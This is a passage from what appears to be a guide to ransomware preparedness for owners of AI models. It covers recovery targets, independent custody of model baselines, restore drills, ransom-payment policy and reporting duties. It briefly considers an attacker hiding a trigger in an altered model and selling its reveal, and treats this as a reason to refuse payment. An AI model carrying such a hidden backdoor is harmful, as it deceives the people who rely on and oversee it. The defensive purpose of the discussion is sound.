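A September 2026 attack on a group of UK schools shows why one recovery-point target isn't enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* reports that the attack ran from September 10 to 19 and encrypted 37 machines. An intruder might spend the same nine days in the running example's training cluster, where the owner saves every two hours. If the logs showed that the intruder had only locked files, the owner would lose at most $12,288 of work. Without that evidence, the owner might have to go back nine days, or 216 hours, at a cost of about $1.33 million.

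The owner should therefore set one target for files that are locked and another for files that may have been altered. More frequent backups help meet the target for locked files, while meeting the other depends on logs that show what the intruder could change and when. In the schools' case, even nine days could be too short, because the investigators couldn't determine how the attackers got in.

A recovery-time target also has to be physically possible. At the speeds Kliukovkin measured, downloading and checking a 980 GB checkpoint takes 4.3 hours, so a four-hour target for resuming training would fail even if every other step were instant. For the 140 GB released model, the same steps take 37 minutes, so a one-hour target would leave 23 minutes to prepare clean servers and test the model.

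The target should then depend on what faster recovery is worth. Suppose clean standby servers would end the customer service's outage three hours sooner, and each hour of outage costs $5,000. The servers would save $15,000 per attack, so with one attack every ten years, they are worth no more than $1,500 a year as protection against ransomware. If they cost more than that, the owner would need another reason to buy them, such as protection against hardware failures.

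### Independent custody of the baseline

The people who run a model should not have sole control of its digests, golden dataset and expected answers. An intruder could take over one of their accounts, and the team may be tempted to loosen a test that is delaying its release.

In their first recorded activity, the schools' attackers took credentials stored in the backup system, and they later created two administrator accounts. In the Semperis survey, 87% of victims reported attacks on the systems that control logins. The custodian's account therefore has to be outside the company's usual login system, like the backup account described earlier.

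A small company without a separate security team could give custody of the baseline records to someone in finance or to an outside firm. The custodian needs to release the records when two authorized people ask and to refuse unapproved changes, neither of which requires understanding the model. The custodian also needs a deputy who can open the baseline when they are unavailable.

The same custodian could hold each model's lineage records. Megas and colleagues recommend recording the dataset version, training settings and training date, then preserving these records during an investigation.

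### Rehearsals and measures

Written controls can fail without anyone noticing. If a backup stops working at a random time between yearly assessments, it stays broken for six months on average before the next assessment. A quarterly drill cuts that to about six weeks, and a weekly automatic test cuts it to three or four days.

The measures below would show whether the plan works, because each comes from a test or a record instead of an opinion.

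| Measure | How to obtain it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of locked copies that restore and load | Restore one randomly chosen model or checkpoint each week | Files are missing, damaged or unreadable |
| Time from alert to write block | Run a harmless imitation of ransomware on spare files | The detector is slow, or software is waiting for a person |
| Time from alert to limited service | Restore a released model in a full drill | The recovery-time target is unrealistic |
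| Share of bad copies that responders reject | Hide a few altered checkpoints among clean ones | The team can't choose a safe restore point |
| Share of healthy models that the gate blocks | Test several approved releases | Staff may start to ignore the gate |
| How far back usable logs go | Ask for a complete record from a random past date | Investigators won't be able to date an intrusion |

A few successful drills are weak evidence that recovery will work. A recovery process that fails half the time would still pass four quarterly drills about 6% of the time. Weekly automatic tests are much more informative, because a process that fails only 10% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing all 52 in a year. But these tests only check files and software, so the owner still needs full drills to find out whether people can reach each other and make decisions.

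Each failed test should lead to a correction with a named owner and a deadline, as the coalition recommends after real incidents. The team should repeat the test after the correction is made.

### A policy on paying

Before an attack, the owner should decide who can approve a ransom payment, who must advise them and what evidence they need. Souppaya and colleagues recommend using the attack's estimated impact in a cost-benefit analysis. The limit given earlier, the probability that payment works multiplied by the loss it would prevent, is a good starting point.

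Surveys are little help in estimating that probability for a model. In the Semperis survey, 59% of respondents had paid at least once, a higher share than Sophos or Verizon found, but none of these sources shows how often payment restored a usable model. Semperis also found that 69% of victims had suffered more than one successful attack in a year. Victims therefore need to close the attackers' way in whether or not they pay, although the figure doesn't prove that paying invites another attack.

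If payment is still an option, the owner should first ask the attacker to decrypt a weight file whose digest the owner recorded before the attack. A match would prove that the attacker can restore that file exactly, but other files may have different keys, so the attacker might not be able to restore them.

Paying an attacker to reveal the trigger hidden in an altered model is a much worse deal. The attacker could reveal one trigger and keep another secret, and the owner could not reliably rule this out. The owner would still need to restore a clean copy or retrain the model, so a sensible policy would refuse to pay for this information.

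The ransom-payment policy also needs legal advice, since paying a group under government sanctions can be illegal. Souppaya and colleagues suggest considering insurance, especially for small and medium-sized businesses. Before buying insurance, the owner should check whether it covers retraining a model and reconstructing its data, or only restoring ordinary files and replacing lost income.

### Duties to report

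Reporting duties depend on the country, the industry and the data involved. The coalition lists US rules including CIRCIA for critical infrastructure, HIPAA for health information and separate breach-notification laws in all 50 states. For the EU, it lists NIS2 for critical infrastructure, DORA for financial institutions and the GDPR for personal data. The owner should find out in advance which rules apply and record each deadline beside the name of the person who will file the report.

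An attack may be reportable even if nobody stole data, because the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes destruction, loss and alteration. A company that loses access to training data containing personal information may have to report the attack, depending on the risk to the people concerned. An inventory of which datasets contain personal information would help the company decide much faster.

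Voluntary reports would also help other defenders. The coalition recommends contributing to MITRE ATLAS, and Souppaya and colleagues note that sharing information may make ransomware less profitable. Because so little has been publicly recorded about attacks on model files, the most useful details would be basic: which formats the attacker encrypted, whether any copies survived and how long recovery took.

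### A separate framework or an extension?

The argument for extending existing frameworks is that protecting AI systems takes mostly the same work as protecting other systems. Megas and colleagues write that encryption and backups protect AI data much as they protect other software. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos argues that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks without fundamentally changing how attackers behave. Many companies already use NIST's framework, so a few additions would be easier to adopt than a new set of controls.

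One argument for a separate framework is that the general ones offer little guidance on restoring a model. An entry that recommends "standard cybersecurity practices" doesn't mention saving the optimizer state or recording a behavioural baseline. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that AI systems create problems that traditional response playbooks weren't designed to handle. A specialist tool can also be released sooner. RAID-AI is already available, while NIST is still revising a draft from December 2025.

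Extending an existing framework is the better choice because ransomware also affects systems outside the AI system. ENCFORGE targets office documents and passwords as well as weights, and the training cluster often shares its login system with the rest of the company. With two separate plans, two commanders could give conflicting orders about the same storage. A company could keep one ransomware plan and add a short section on models that covers the right-hand column of the table of gaps. RAID-AI would then be useful as a checklist for the first workshop, and the company could check its answers with restoration tests and an outside assessor.
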